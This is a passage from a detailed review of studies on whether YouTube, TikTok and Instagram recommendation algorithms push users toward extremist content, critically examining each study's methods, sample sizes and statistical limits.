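Hosseinmardi and colleagues, by contrast, found that in sessions of at least 20 videos, far-right videos were spread almost evenly from beginning to end, with slightly more near the beginning. Far-right videos also made up a smaller share of long sessions than of short ones. So did every other political category, because people who kept watching mostly watched something other than news.

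The result is good evidence against a strong pull on the average viewer, but an average can hide people moving in opposite directions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 long sessions begin with a far-right video. If 30 of those 50 viewers have switched to music by the last video, and 10 of the other 950 have followed recommendations to the far right, the far-right share still falls from 5% to 3%.

The test would also miss a slow change over several months. About 80% of sessions contained only one video, which leaves no path to analyse. Someone could click one homepage recommendation each evening and gradually become a regular far-right viewer without any single session growing more extreme.

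### A browser extension that recorded recommendations

Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues recorded what people watched on YouTube and also what the site recommended to them, which was the main thing missing from the Nielsen data. Their study, *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube videos*, appeared in *Science Advances* in 2023. Its 1,181 American participants installed a browser extension that saved a copy of each YouTube page they opened between July and December 2020. The subscribe button on those pages also showed whether the participant subscribed to the channel.

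The researchers combined several published lists into 290 "extremist" channels, such as David Duke's, and 322 "alternative" ones, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. Joe Rogan's channel accounted for more than a fifth of the time participants spent on alternative channels. The researchers recruited extra participants who had high resentment or used YouTube heavily, then weighted the results to resemble the adult population.

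During the study, 15% of participants watched an alternative channel and 6% an extremist one, compared with 44% who watched mainstream news. The median viewer of extremist channels watched them for 0.6 minutes a week. About seven people, or 0.6% of participants, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels, so findings about the heaviest viewers depend on very few individuals.

Many participants had answered questions about race and gender in late 2018, before the study began. Those who scored high on hostile sexism, for instance by agreeing that women who lose fairly to men typically complain of discrimination, later watched far more of both kinds of channel. Chen and colleagues' model predicts 0.08 minutes of extremist video a week for someone with the lowest score and 51 minutes for someone with the highest. Racial resentment also predicted viewing, but not once the model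 included hostile sexism. The two scores were too closely correlated for the study to separate them well.

Subscribers to the channel being watched accounted for 55% of views of extremist channels' videos, and people who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85%. About 47% of extremist-channel views followed a visit to a page outside YouTube, only slightly more than the 41% for ordinary channels. The clearest difference was in which outside sites people had visited, with 9% of extremist-channel views following a visit to sites such as Gab and 4chan, which have few rules and relatively small audiences.

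### How often Chen and colleagues found a rabbit hole

Earlier writers on rabbit holes seldom defined the term precisely. Chen and colleagues defined it by four conditions and counted how many cases remained after adding each one.

| Condition, added to those above it | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
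| The new channel was of a more extreme type than the one they were watching | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| They did not subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| They subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only 1% of participants met all four conditions and reached an extremist channel. The researchers call these figures lower bounds, partly because the extension did not record viewing on phones.

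One click is enough to meet this definition, which makes it looser than the usual idea of a sequence that grows steadily more extreme. But its conditions about subscriptions make it stricter. If a recommendation introduces someone to an extremist channel and they subscribe, none of the extremist recommendations they follow afterwards count. The definition therefore measures how people first reach such channels, not how YouTube might keep them there.

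When participants in the study watched an extremist video, 41% of the recommendations beside it led to other extremist videos. Subscribers to extremist channels, about 3% of participants, received 45% of all extremist recommendations, more than 20 times as many per person as everyone else. The other 55% went to people with no known subscription to an extremist channel, who accounted for about half of the times anyone followed an extremist recommendation. Such cases were rare, and some of these people may have had subscriptions the extension didn't detect.

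### Whether creators lead their viewers or follow them

Neither browsing study measured whether watching changed anyone's beliefs. Sarmad Chandio and Rishab Nithyanand came closer in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, published in March 2026. They surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later, and obtained a record of what the respondents watched on YouTube in between.

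The survey asked how far people would support illegal or violent action on behalf of their own views. Each person answered questions on two of five issues: race, abortion, immigration, vaccines and climate change. The researchers used whichever issue showed the larger increase and classed 158 people whose scores had risen by at least about 1.45 points on a seven-point scale as "more extreme". They classed another 855 as unchanged. Only 52 of the "more extreme" group and 286 of the unchanged group had watched enough YouTube to analyse.

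Choosing the larger of two changes exaggerates movement, because people's answers vary from one survey to the next. The average increase on any single issue was at most 0.13 points, but the average of the larger changes was 0.47. Some of the 52 may therefore have given different answers without becoming more radical.

The more extreme group watched videos whose language scored 7% higher for anger and 13% higher for grievance. But anger in this group's viewing fell over the year, while it rose in the unchanged group's. This trend doesn't support the idea that people are radicalised by a steady move towards angrier videos, though a high level of anger might still radicalise them without increasing.

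Chandio and Nithyanand also examined 34 channels that the more extreme group watched unusually heavily. New videos on these channels scored 40% higher for anger than those on channels the group watched less. About 70% of the heavily watched channels were news channels, including CNN, Fox and MSNBC, compared with 34% of the others. The difference in anger may mostly reflect the difference between news and entertainment.

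Munger had proposed testing whether creators adapt to their audiences, and Chandio and Nithyanand tested a version of this with Granger causality, a method that checks whether one series of numbers helps to predict another. For anger, the model is

Anger watched today = a + Σ bₖ × (anger watched k days ago) + Σ cₖ × (anger in new videos k days ago)

If the terms with c significantly improve the prediction, changes in what creators publish tend to come before changes in what people watch. Swapping the two series tests whether changes in viewing tend to come first.

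In the more extreme group, creators' output helped predict viewing for three of six features: anger, language about power and references to outsiders. Viewing helped predict output only for anger. In the unchanged group, viewing predicted output for two features, but output didn't predict viewing for any. Chandio and Nithyanand conclude that creators mainly lead the more extreme audience, with a feedback loop between creators and viewers for anger.

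This is weak evidence. Six of 24 tests were significant, but the researchers reported whichever time lag gave the strongest result. Chance alone would produce about one significant result with one lag per test, and about five with five independent lags. Because neighbouring lags overlap, the number expected by chance lies between the two. News events could also create the pattern without any influence in either direction. After Russia invaded Ukraine, for example, channels could publish angry videos at once and viewers could watch them over the following days.

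The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot establish causes. They also had no record of recommendations. Their study's main contribution is its design, which follows changes in the same people's viewing and support for violence. A study with the same design and a much larger sample could give a clearer answer.

### The case for a motivated minority

*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a review in *Nature* by Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), argues that these patterns hold well beyond YouTube. It concludes that most people see little false or extremist content, that a small fringe with strong motives to seek it out sees most of it, and that public debate exaggerates the role of algorithms. On Twitter, for instance, 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposure to links from dubious websites around the 2016 election. In another study, less than 1% of Americans consumed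 85% of the vaccine-sceptical content.

The review incorrectly attributes about 80% of exposure to extremist YouTube channels to 6.3% of users, citing Chen and colleagues. Their published paper attributes that share to even fewer people, 0.6% of participants for watch time and 1.1% for views. The 6.3% figure may come from an earlier version, since Dartmouth says the work first appeared in an Anti-Defamation League report.

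The review is also not fully independent of the YouTube studies. Nyhan co-wrote the Chen study, and two of his co-authors on the review, David Rothschild and Duncan Watts, co-wrote the Nielsen study. This overlap does not make the data wrong, and separate teams found similar concentration on other platforms.

Viewing was concentrated in a minority of users, but this does not explain how that minority formed. The Nielsen records cover the years before YouTube's filter but do not include recommendations. Chen and colleagues recorded recommendations, but only after the filter had been running for more than a year. No outside study has logged what YouTube recommended to a representative sample of real viewers in 2016 or 2017, when any push towards the far right could have been strongest.

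Someone who subscribed to an extremist channel in 2017 because YouTube had recommended it would appear in Chen and colleagues' data as a motivated subscriber. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* also makes the point that a link between attitudes and subscriptions does not rule out that viewers first found the channels through the algorithm.

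Chen and colleagues acknowledge that earlier recommendations may have increased some participants' resentment before it was measured in 2018. Resentment scores barely changed between 2018 and 2020, with correlations of 0.92 for race and 0.79 for gender, which makes it less likely that a few videos could shift them much. But stable scores among adults over two years don't show how those attitudes first developed.

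Budak and colleagues accept several of these limits. They write that the problem may have been worse before platforms responded to criticism, and may still be worse outside the United States and western Europe, where there is less research and platforms spend less on moderation. They also recommend measuring exposure among the heaviest consumers, where they expect the greatest risk of harm, instead of relying on averages.

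### What a rare effect means at scale

A study that finds almost no effect on typical viewers can still miss an important effect on a small number of people. Suppose a platform has 200 million users, and 1% of them follow a recommendation to an extremist channel they had not sought out. If one in 100 of these people becomes a regular viewer, and one in 100 regular viewers comes to support violence, that is 200 people. Chen and colleagues found the 1% share over a few months, but the other two rates are invented.

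| Outcome | Share of users | People on the platform | Expected among 1,181 people | Expected among 309,813 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the recommendation | 1 in 100 | 2,000,000 | 12 | 3,098 |
| Becomes a regular viewer | 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.1 | 31 |
| Comes to support violence | 1 in 1,000,000 | 200 | 0.001 | 0.3 |

A sample the size of Chen and colleagues' would have an 89% chance of including none of the new regular viewers. Even a panel as large as Nielsen's would have a 73% chance of including nobody who came to support violence. Researchers using either sample could accurately report that they observed no radicalisation, even though 200 people on the platform had become more dangerous.

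Budak and colleagues warn against treating a large total as proof of a large effect. Facebook estimated that posts by Russian trolls reached up to 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, but the posts made up only 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. That share matters more if persuasion takes constant repetition, while the number of people reached matters more if one video can lead someone to subscribe.

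As with the parents who joined the conspiracy group, some of the 200 might have found the same channels anyway. Recommendations may also draw other people away from extremist channels. If they led 50 people to support violence but kept 80 others from it, 30 fewer people would support violence overall. Multiplying a rate by a huge audience doesn't show whether the overall effect is harmful, because that depends on rates that nobody has measured.

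Directly measuring whether extremist recommendations lead people to support violence would take an enormous experiment. If one user in a million would come to support violence without such recommendations and two in a million would with them, researchers would need about 24 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only a platform could run a test of that size, so outsiders have looked for smaller, more frequent effects. For example, in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) compared real viewers with bots that copied their histories.

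## Tests that isolate YouTube's recommender from the viewer

Researchers cannot use browsing records to separate a viewer's taste from the recommender's influence, because each shapes the other. YouTube recommends far-right videos to people who have watched them, and those people may have watched them because YouTube recommended them. Audits that only follow recommendations show what YouTube offers, but not what the same person would otherwise have watched, which is the baseline needed for any claim of amplification.

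Researchers separate the recommender's influence from the viewer's by holding one of them fixed. They can replace the viewer's choices with a rule about which recommendation to click, or give several accounts the same viewing history and vary only what the accounts do next.

### 100,000 accounts trained on partisan videos

*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest of these tests. The researchers created 100,000 test accounts and assigned each to one of five groups, from very left to very right. Each account watched 100 videos from its group, for 30 seconds apiece. Software then recorded the account's homepage, opened one of the training videos and followed the "up next" recommendation 20 times.

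The researchers rated a video's politics by who had shared it on Twitter. They counted how many well-known left-wing (L) and right-wing (R) accounts the sharers followed and calculated

Slant = (R − L) ÷ (R + L)

If the people who shared a video followed 90 right-wing accounts and 10 left-wing ones, its slant was 0.8. Videos above 0.6 counted as very right and those below −0.6 as very left.

Homepage recommendations mostly matched the accounts' training. The first recommendation was very right for 65.5% of very-right accounts and very left for 58.0% of very-left ones. Across the first eight recommendations, the shares fell to 48.0% and 33.6%. Of the first recommendations to very-left accounts, 16% were right or very right, while 8% of those to very-right accounts were left or very left.

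Following "up next" had a weaker effect. For very-right accounts, the share of very-right videos was 1.7 times its starting level after one step and almost 1.4 times after 20, so it did not rise steadily. Very-left accounts had no lasting increase. The very-right videos that very-right accounts watched became slightly more extreme, as their average slant rose from 0.77 to 0.79. That change is statistically significant but covers only a twentieth of the range from 0.6 to 1.

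Haroon and colleagues also counted recommendations from 4,150 channels that earlier audits had put in categories they considered problematic. These channels' share of recommendations rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, then declined. The decline may be an artefact, because the earlier audits had classified 38% of the channels that appeared at the first step but only 22% of those at the twentieth.

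| Accounts trained on | Problematic recommendations along the trail | Share of the group's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Very-left videos | 17,374 | 1.1% |
| Left videos | 15,132 | 0.9% |
| Centre videos | 16,101 | 1.0% |
| Right videos | 19,239 | 1.2% |
| Very-right videos | 22,146 | 1.4% |

The shares in the table, calculated from the paper's totals, are lower than the percentages for individual steps, so the researchers must have used different denominators. By either measure, very-right accounts received about 50% more problematic recommendations than left-wing ones.

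About 36% of all accounts, and 40% of very-right ones, received at least one problematic recommendation out of about 80. The average was less than one per account. The category is broad and includes socialist, religious conservative and Intellectual Dark Web channels, as well as QAnon and white identitarian ones.

The test accounts had watched only political videos, and they accepted every "up next" recommendation. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who led the 2020 audit of radicalisation pathways, praised the study's scale. But he told Iyer (2023), in *New Study Suggests Right-Wing Bias in YouTube Recommendation Algorithm*, that it was unclear how far the results applied to real people, because the accounts lacked real viewing histories and real people do not follow recommendations blindly.

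### Bots that copy real viewers

Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave their bots real viewing histories of 120 videos each, taken from Americans on Nielsen's panel between October 2021 and December 2022. For each history, four bots logged in to separate Google accounts and watched the first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the person's remaining 60 videos, while the other three each followed a fixed rule. One always clicked the top video beside the current one, another picked at random from the top 30 beside it, and the third picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage.

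The researchers gave every channel a partisan score, which was based on the Reddit communities that shared its videos. They then calculated

Preference = average score of the person's own videos − average score of the rule-following bot's videos

If a person's remaining videos averaged 0.20 and the bot's averaged 0.12, the difference of 0.08 would measure the person's preference for more partisan videos than the recommender supplied. A negative difference would mean blindly following recommendations led to more partisan videos than the person chose.

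People whose political viewing was mostly far-right accounted for only about 1% of the histories, so the researchers oversampled them. They used 125 histories, 32 from centrist viewers and 93 from far-right viewers, whom they divided into light, medium and heavy consumers. They ran most comparisons three times because YouTube's recommendations vary even for identical accounts.

For centrist viewers, the gap between the person and the bots was small. It widened as far-right consumption increased, and the heaviest consumers watched much more partisan videos than the bots that had copied them. The paper's regression gives these baseline gaps, on a scale where one standard deviation is 0.08:

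| Rule the bot followed | Baseline gap | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Top video beside the current one | 0.029 | 0.36 |
| Random video beside the current one | 0.016 | 0.20 |
| Random homepage video | 0.047 | 0.59 |

These numbers are the constants in an equation that also includes how many centre, right and far-right videos the bots had watched. They describe the average viewer only if the researchers measured each count as a difference from its average, which the paper does not specify. The effect of heavy consumption is clearer, with twenty more far-right videos in the first half of a history widening the gap by roughly 0.04 to 0.06, or half to three-quarters of a standard deviation.

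Hosseinmardi and colleagues also tested whether YouTube overreacts when someone watches several far-right videos in quick succession. Earlier research had found that such bursts predict more partisan viewing afterwards. In this experiment, real viewers kept watching partisan videos after a burst, while YouTube recommended milder ones to bots with the same history. This suggests a burst reflects a change in the viewer's interests. The main results were similar for far-left viewers and for bots that subscribed to the viewer's three most-watched channels.

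In a second experiment, bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist viewer's. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after the bots had watched 30 to 40 moderate videos. The homepage became neutral on average after about 30, but a few far-right recommendations remained even after 90. When bots started with 120 videos from the far-right history, the homepage adjusted more slowly but the sidebar did not. Recommendations to Schellingerhout and colleagues' conspiracy accounts may have seemed harder to change partly because those accounts watched only 15 unrelated videos.

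The bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and the histories came only from desktop computers. A channel's partisan score also doesn't measure hateful or conspiratorial content. "Far right" in this study means more than two standard deviations to the right of the average channel.

A more fundamental limit is that the study compares real viewers with bots that follow recommendations blindly, not with people who receive no recommendations. Suppose two of the 20 videos recommended to someone are far right, and the person clicks only on those two. A bot choosing at random would watch far-right videos 10% of the time, so the method would attribute the other 90 percentage points to preference. Yet the person might never have found either video if YouTube had not recommended it. The headline of Elizabeth Nolan Brown's *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*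 (2024) therefore goes further than the evidence. Heavy partisans would have watched milder videos if they had followed recommendations blindly, but this does not show that the recommendations they received made their viewing milder.

### Real users who clicked by assigned rules

In *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2026), Brown, Bisbee and colleagues at New York University used real people instead of bots. They recruited 1,639 Americans in autumn 2020, who logged in to their own YouTube accounts, installed a browser extension that recorded their recommendations, and began with one of 24 randomly assigned videos. Some then clicked on whichever recommendation interested them most, while others followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking the second recommendation.

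Republicans received somewhat more conservative recommendations than other participants, but only when people chose videos for themselves. The difference disappeared among those who followed a rule for choosing, although YouTube still had their full viewing histories. Brown and colleagues conclude that users' own choices are the main cause of mild echo chambers, in which people mostly see views like their own.

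The current video had a much stronger influence. Its political leaning strongly predicted that of the next recommendations, whether or not participants chose freely, and the effect of earlier videos faded after about two steps. Brown and colleagues call this a "content rabbit hole", although the material does not necessarily become more extreme.

Recommendations became narrower as people continued, but not more extreme on average. They moved towards moderately conservative videos for Democrats and Republicans alike. *Echochambers and Rabbit Holes* (2026) suggests that YouTube may have a larger number of conservative videos, or that such videos may attract more views, watch time and likes. In the second case, a system trained on engagement could favour them without any political intent.

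The researchers have changed their interpretation of the echo chambers. Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2022) had concluded in *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias* that the algorithm itself pushed users into mild ones. That version covered 527 people, all following assigned rules, and found a small but statistically significant difference between liberals and conservatives. The later result deserves more weight because it is based on a larger sample and a direct comparison with free choice, but such a small effect evidently depends on the sample and how researchers group people.

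Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*, the team's account of the earlier version, also reports that 14 of the 527 participants, about 3%, reached recommendations that were both unusually narrow and more liberal or conservative than 95% of all those recorded. With a sample this size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5% to 4.5%. The participants were volunteers and each completed only one session, so these figures cannot be applied to YouTube's whole audience or to months of viewing.

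### Election-fraud videos for people who doubted the result

An average of political slant can also miss differences on a particular subject. In *Election Fraud, YouTube, and Public Perception of the Legitimacy of President Biden*, Bisbee, Brown and colleagues (2022) studied 361 people who took part between 29 October and 8 December 2020. Participants followed assigned rules for 20 clicks, then answered questions about the election, including how worried they were, from 0 to 100, that officials were counting fraudulent ballots.

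The least worried participants received about four recommendations for videos about election fraud, and the most worried received about twelve, out of roughly 410 each. Participants could not have caused this difference by choosing fraud videos during the test. The difference shrank but persisted when the researchers controlled for age, education, party and other characteristics. It also persisted when they controlled for viewing history among the participants who had shared theirs.

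The extra eight videos were 2% of what a worried participant saw. Even if each were a full point more conservative than the video it replaced, on Brown and colleagues' scale from −2 to 2, the participant's average would move by only 0.02. The New York team's two findings are therefore compatible. YouTube's recommendations could have almost the same average slant for Republicans and Democrats while offering three times as many fraud videos to the people most inclined to believe them.

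In every group, recommendations that refuted Donald Trump's fraud claims outnumbered those that endorsed them, although the gap was smaller among the most worried participants. The counts of four and twelve are approximate, because software selected the videos from words in their titles, descriptions and tags. People who checked the selected videos judged that only about 290 of some 1,300 concerned the fraud claims. The rest included other election coverage.

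Participants answered the questions after seeing the recommendations, but Bisbee and colleagues think it unlikely that glimpsing titles changed their beliefs. The researchers did not account for subscriptions. If sceptics subscribed to channels that began covering fraud that autumn, YouTube could have recommended those channels without inferring anything about viewers' opinions of the election. Most participants were Democrats, so the study included few of the people the researchers were most interested in, and they think it may have underestimated the effect.

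### The amplification paradox

Audits that follow recommendations blindly often find that they lead to more niche or extreme videos, but studies of real viewers find that recommendations account for little extreme viewing. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023), Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West argue that both findings can be right. A recommender may offer niche videos to anyone who clicks blindly, but most real viewers ignore them, so the system learns to offer them less.

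One simulation used 600 users and 600 videos on five topics, from far left to far right. For each user, the recommender found the ten others with the most similar histories and suggested videos those ten had watched. When a user started with one far-right video and then clicked at random, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. When users followed their preferences, those who started in the centre were rarely offered extreme videos and rarely chose them.

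Horta Ribeiro and colleagues judged whether a topic was amplified by comparing what users watched with what those users would have chosen from the whole catalogue. By this standard, the recommender reduced viewing of extreme videos. Nothing in the model depends on politics, so the same should apply to a harmless minority interest such as Japanese carpentry.

A simpler simulation shows the mechanism. Suppose 10% of a site's videos are niche, and the recommender determines the niche share of each viewer's list by this rule:

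Share offered = 8% + ½ × niche share of what the viewer watched in the previous round

A blind clicker watches whatever share the list contains. Other viewers are w times as likely to choose a given niche video as a given ordinary one, so

Share watched = (w × share offered) ÷ (w × share offered + 1 − share offered)

An uninterested viewer has a w of 0.1 and an enthusiast has a w of 4. All three start with no history, so the recommender offers each of them 8% in the first round. The blind clicker's share then rises to 12%, 14% and 15%. The enthusiast watches 26% in the first round (32 ÷ 124), which raises the next offer to 21%. After 20 rounds the results are:

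| Viewer | Niche share offered | Niche share watched | Share they would choose from the whole catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind clicker | 16% | 16% | 10% |
| Uninterested viewer | 8.5% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Enthusiast | 47% | 78% | 31% |

An audit using accounts that click on recommendations regardless of content would correctly find that following recommendations doubles exposure to niche content, from 8% to 16%. But an uninterested viewer watches slightly less of it than they would if they chose from the whole catalogue. If nearly all viewers are uninterested, a study of typical viewers will find almost no effect.

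The enthusiast's result also shows how the counterfactual-bot method can miss amplification. With the recommender, niche videos made up 78% of the enthusiast's viewing in the second 20 rounds, more than double the 31% they would have watched when choosing from the whole catalogue. If a bot copied the enthusiast for the first 20 rounds and then clicked at random for the next 20, niche videos would make up an average of 19% of its viewing in the second half. A researcher using the method would attribute the 59-point difference between the bot and the enthusiast to the enthusiast's preferences, and conclude that the recommender has a moderating influence.

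Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' simulation did not produce this effect for enthusiasts. Even users who started with far-right videos watched no more of them than they would have chosen from the catalogue. The difference arises because the simpler recommender responds very strongly to what each viewer watches. The researchers tested only one set of parameters and compared their model to an "existence proof", which shows one way the conflicting findings could fit together without establishing that YouTube works this way. Their model also assumes that preferences never change, so it cannot be used to study radicalisation.

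### Where the studies still disagree

The tests disagree about which side YouTube favours. Haroon and colleagues found a right-wing bias. Even their centrist accounts received a right or very-right video as the first homepage recommendation 44% of the time, and about thirty accounts trained on an equal mix of very-left and very-right videos also received mostly right-leaning ones. Brown and colleagues also found a moderately conservative drift. But *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* reached the opposite conclusion in 2023 with 360 bots, each logged in to a new account. The studies rated videos differently, and bias also depends on the baseline, since a recommender can lean right compared with an even split between left and right but lean left compared with the videos available.

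Haroon and colleagues found that YouTube's homepage matched an account's politics more closely than "up next" did, whereas Hosseinmardi and colleagues found the homepage milder than the recommendations beside videos. The accounts' viewing histories may explain the disagreement. Haroon's accounts had watched only political videos, so YouTube had no other interests to draw on for their homepages, while Hosseinmardi's bots had copied real people who also watched other things.

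The findings on depth are more consistent than they first appear. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found no meaningful change in partisanship over 60 videos, and Brown and colleagues found no average move towards extremes. Haroon and colleagues also found only tiny changes in slant, but they found a clear rise in problematic channels. A political scale can miss such a rise because a conspiracy channel may be no more left-wing or right-wing than the news channel before it.

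Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran their bots in early 2023. They acknowledge that YouTube's 2019 filter may explain why their findings differ from earlier accounts of radicalisation. Testing this would require recreating the old YouTube, which they believe is impossible.

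## New test accounts on TikTok and Instagram

The bots that tested YouTube needed a rule for choosing among recommendations. TikTok, Instagram's Reels and YouTube Shorts don't offer a choice, because they play one short clip at a time and replace it when the user swipes. People can use these feeds without searching, subscribing or clicking on anything, but they react to every clip by watching it through or swiping it away. Someone who gets through 400 clips in three hours gives the system 400 reactions, whereas someone who spends those hours on ten-minute YouTube videos makes 18 choices.

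Clips also play automatically, so a user who is shown one watches it unless they swipe away in time. A user who stays on a racist clip out of shock produces the same watch time as one who enjoys it. Researchers therefore cannot view the feed through a test account without influencing it, and their results depend heavily on what the account did when it was shown the material they were counting.

### How TikTok's feed changed over 15 days

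In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) tested how TikTok's feed responds to different interests. They created 68 accounts that appeared to belong to Americans aged 18 to 24, half men and half women. They gave each account an interest in the flat-earth theory, vaccines, climate change or US politics. Within each topic, the first 64 accounts were split evenly between the two sides. These accounts also watched cooking videos as a neutral comparison.

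The software gave each account a history by searching TikTok for its topic and watching 25 matching videos in full, liking and bookmarking each one. After a day's pause, it scrolled the For You feed for about an hour a day over 15 days. It treated matching videos the same way and swiped past everything else after one or two seconds. The accounts came across more than 80,000 different videos.

The researchers used a language model, GPT-4.1, to identify matching videos. It classified each video by topic and side taken, using the description, on-screen text and audio transcript. On videos the researchers had labelled by hand, it identified the topic correctly for 95% to 98% and the side for 90% to 100%, depending on the topic. All its topic errors were false positives, so where the audit counted very few videos on a topic, some of those may have been about something else.

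Half of the 64 accounts had watched 25 cooking videos as well as 25 on their topic. Videos matching their interests soon made up around 70% of their feeds, but nearly all of these were about cooking. Watching another 25 videos on the topic after three days made little difference. The other 32 accounts began with only their topic in their watching history, though they watched cooking videos whenever TikTok offered them. For each topic, the table gives the total number of videos on it that eight of these accounts received, and the combined popularity of its ten most common hashtags.

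| Topic | Videos received | Hashtag popularity (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 | 31.1 |
| Flat earth | 735 | 0.6 |
| Vaccines | 126 | 22.3 |
| Climate change | 6 | 1.2 |

An appendix gives lower counts, such as 3,010 for politics, without explaining the difference, but the order of the topics is the same.

The feed adapted to political accounts almost at once. After the first day, videos that matched their interests made up 60% to 80% of their feeds, apart from two short periods when TikTok mostly tried other subjects. Flat-earth videos increased at first, but after five days cooking videos outnumbered them. Vaccine videos were rare from the start, and climate videos were almost absent.

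Pecher and colleagues call the move towards cooking a "neutralising" effect and see signs that TikTok suppresses some topics. The accounts caused part of the effect, because an account that receives no climate videos can only engage with cooking videos. But this does not explain why an account with 25 climate videos in its history was shown almost no others. Popularity does not explain it either, since vaccine hashtags were about 38 times as popular as flat-earth ones. A filter is a plausible explanation, especially as TikTok's search often refused climate queries with a notice that the topic was unavailable. Pecher and colleagues could not inspect the system to confirm this.

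Accounts that had watched videos promoting the flat-earth theory mainly received more flat-earth videos. Accounts that had watched anti-vaccine videos received an average of only two videos about vaccines, for or against, in 15 days. In politics, accounts on both sides received mostly videos that supported their own side, and the balance did not shift over time.

The last four accounts watched political videos from both sides for nine days in January 2026. The left-leaning share of their political recommendations rose from roughly 85% to 90% (from about −0.7 to −0.8 on a scale from −1, all left-leaning, to 1, all right-leaning). Pecher and colleagues suggest that current events may explain this. They cite an audit from the 2024 presidential race that found TikTok favoured Republican content. Some of the same team had concluded in 2025 that the results of TikTok audits reproduce poorly and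 stay valid only briefly.

### Accounts that rewarded the clips under study

In *Recommending Toxicity*, Baker, Ging and Andreasen (2024) of Dublin City University looked for the "manosphere", a loose network of anti-feminist and male-supremacist communities. They used eight experimental accounts aged 16 or 18, four on TikTok and four on YouTube Shorts. Half of the accounts searched for terms such as "football" and "gym tips", and the others for terms such as "Andrew Tate", the best-known manosphere influencer. Each account scrolled through eight rounds of 50 clips and made one search between rounds.

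Whenever a manosphere, racist or anti-LGBTQ clip appeared, the researchers watched and liked it, even on the accounts meant to represent people interested in football. The table shows the share of clips they classed as toxic, averaged over the two accounts of each kind.

| Accounts | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, ordinary searches | 0% | 7% | 51% | 76% |
| TikTok, manosphere searches | 1% | 18% | 43% | 67% |
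| Shorts, ordinary searches | 3% | 35% | 87% | 66% |
| Shorts, manosphere searches | 10% | 87% | 83% | 83% |

By the end, TikTok was showing slightly more toxic clips to the football accounts than to the accounts that had searched for Tate. All the accounts had liked dozens of such clips by then, which probably influenced the recommendations more than a handful of searches. The later rounds therefore show what TikTok recommends to a boy who likes every toxic clip he sees, regardless of his initial interest.

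The first toxic clip is better evidence of what a new user might see, because it appeared before the researchers had shown interest in any such clip. It appeared after 7 and 15 minutes on the TikTok accounts that made ordinary searches. Two YouTube Shorts accounts received manosphere clips within about two minutes, before they had searched for anything.

"Toxic" is a broad label here. More than half of the toxic clips on Shorts promoted what Baker and colleagues call alpha masculinity, meaning dominance, physical strength and hiding emotion, without openly attacking women. Some of these clips would not break any platform's rules. Tate's own accounts were inactive, but he appeared in 582 of the 1,600 clips on Shorts because other users kept reposting him. A filter that blocks accounts would have missed nearly all of this material, while one that recognises his face or voice would also catch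 news reports about him.

In November 2026 the Nexus Project, an American group that studies antisemitism, ran a similar test on Instagram. *A Guide To Antisemitism On The New Instagram* (Nexus Project, 2026) describes a new account that followed only Instagram's official account, searched for "synagogue" and watched a few suggested videos. *Instagram’s Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that almost the entire feed was antisemitic after the account had watched antisemitic Reels for less than an hour. The group blames Meta's looser moderation since January 2025, but it would need results from the same test before that date to show a change.

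Meta told the reporter that the work contained "both factual inaccuracies and misrepresentations" and that such material "has no place on our platforms". *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account, Searched for Some Innocuous Terms* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes the test she then ran herself. She searched for words such as "rabbi" and opened some of the hateful posts in the results, but did not like or follow anything. Antisemitic conspiracy theories appeared in her home feed within 20 minutes. Like Facebook's "Carol Smith" account, hers had no record of other interests that could have filled the feed with different posts.

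### Accounts that tried not to influence the feed

Journalisten's *De avslöjade att Tiktoks och Instagrams algoritmer matar unga med extremt innehåll* (2026) describes how reporters at Swedish Radio created profiles for eight fictional young voters. They scrolled TikTok and Instagram for several hours a day over several months, without making political searches, and analysed more than 10,000 posts with the help of their own AI tool. TikTok showed the profiles Nazi content and posts romanticising violence within minutes. Boys received much more political content than girls.

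TikTok objected that the sample was too small to support any conclusions and said that it removes a lot of content. Matilda Skarehag, one of the reporters, found the first objection strange given the number of posts. Ten thousand posts are enough to show that TikTok recommends Nazi material to people who have not searched for it, but a comparison of boys and girls rests on eight profiles, however many posts each one received. Journalisten does not report what share of the posts was extremist, so the investigation cannot be compared with the Dublin figures.

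The best-known Instagram test of 2026 comes from the Combat Antisemitism Movement, an advocacy group. *Algorithmic Escalation* (Marks, 2026) reports on two new accounts, one following mainstream wellness creators and the other mainstream fitness creators. Each account was used for three 45-minute sessions in May 2026. Of the 59 videos recorded from the wellness account, 32% were antisemitic, either openly or in code. Of the 71 recorded from the fitness account, 17 (24%) were antisemitic, and all 17 appeared on the third day.

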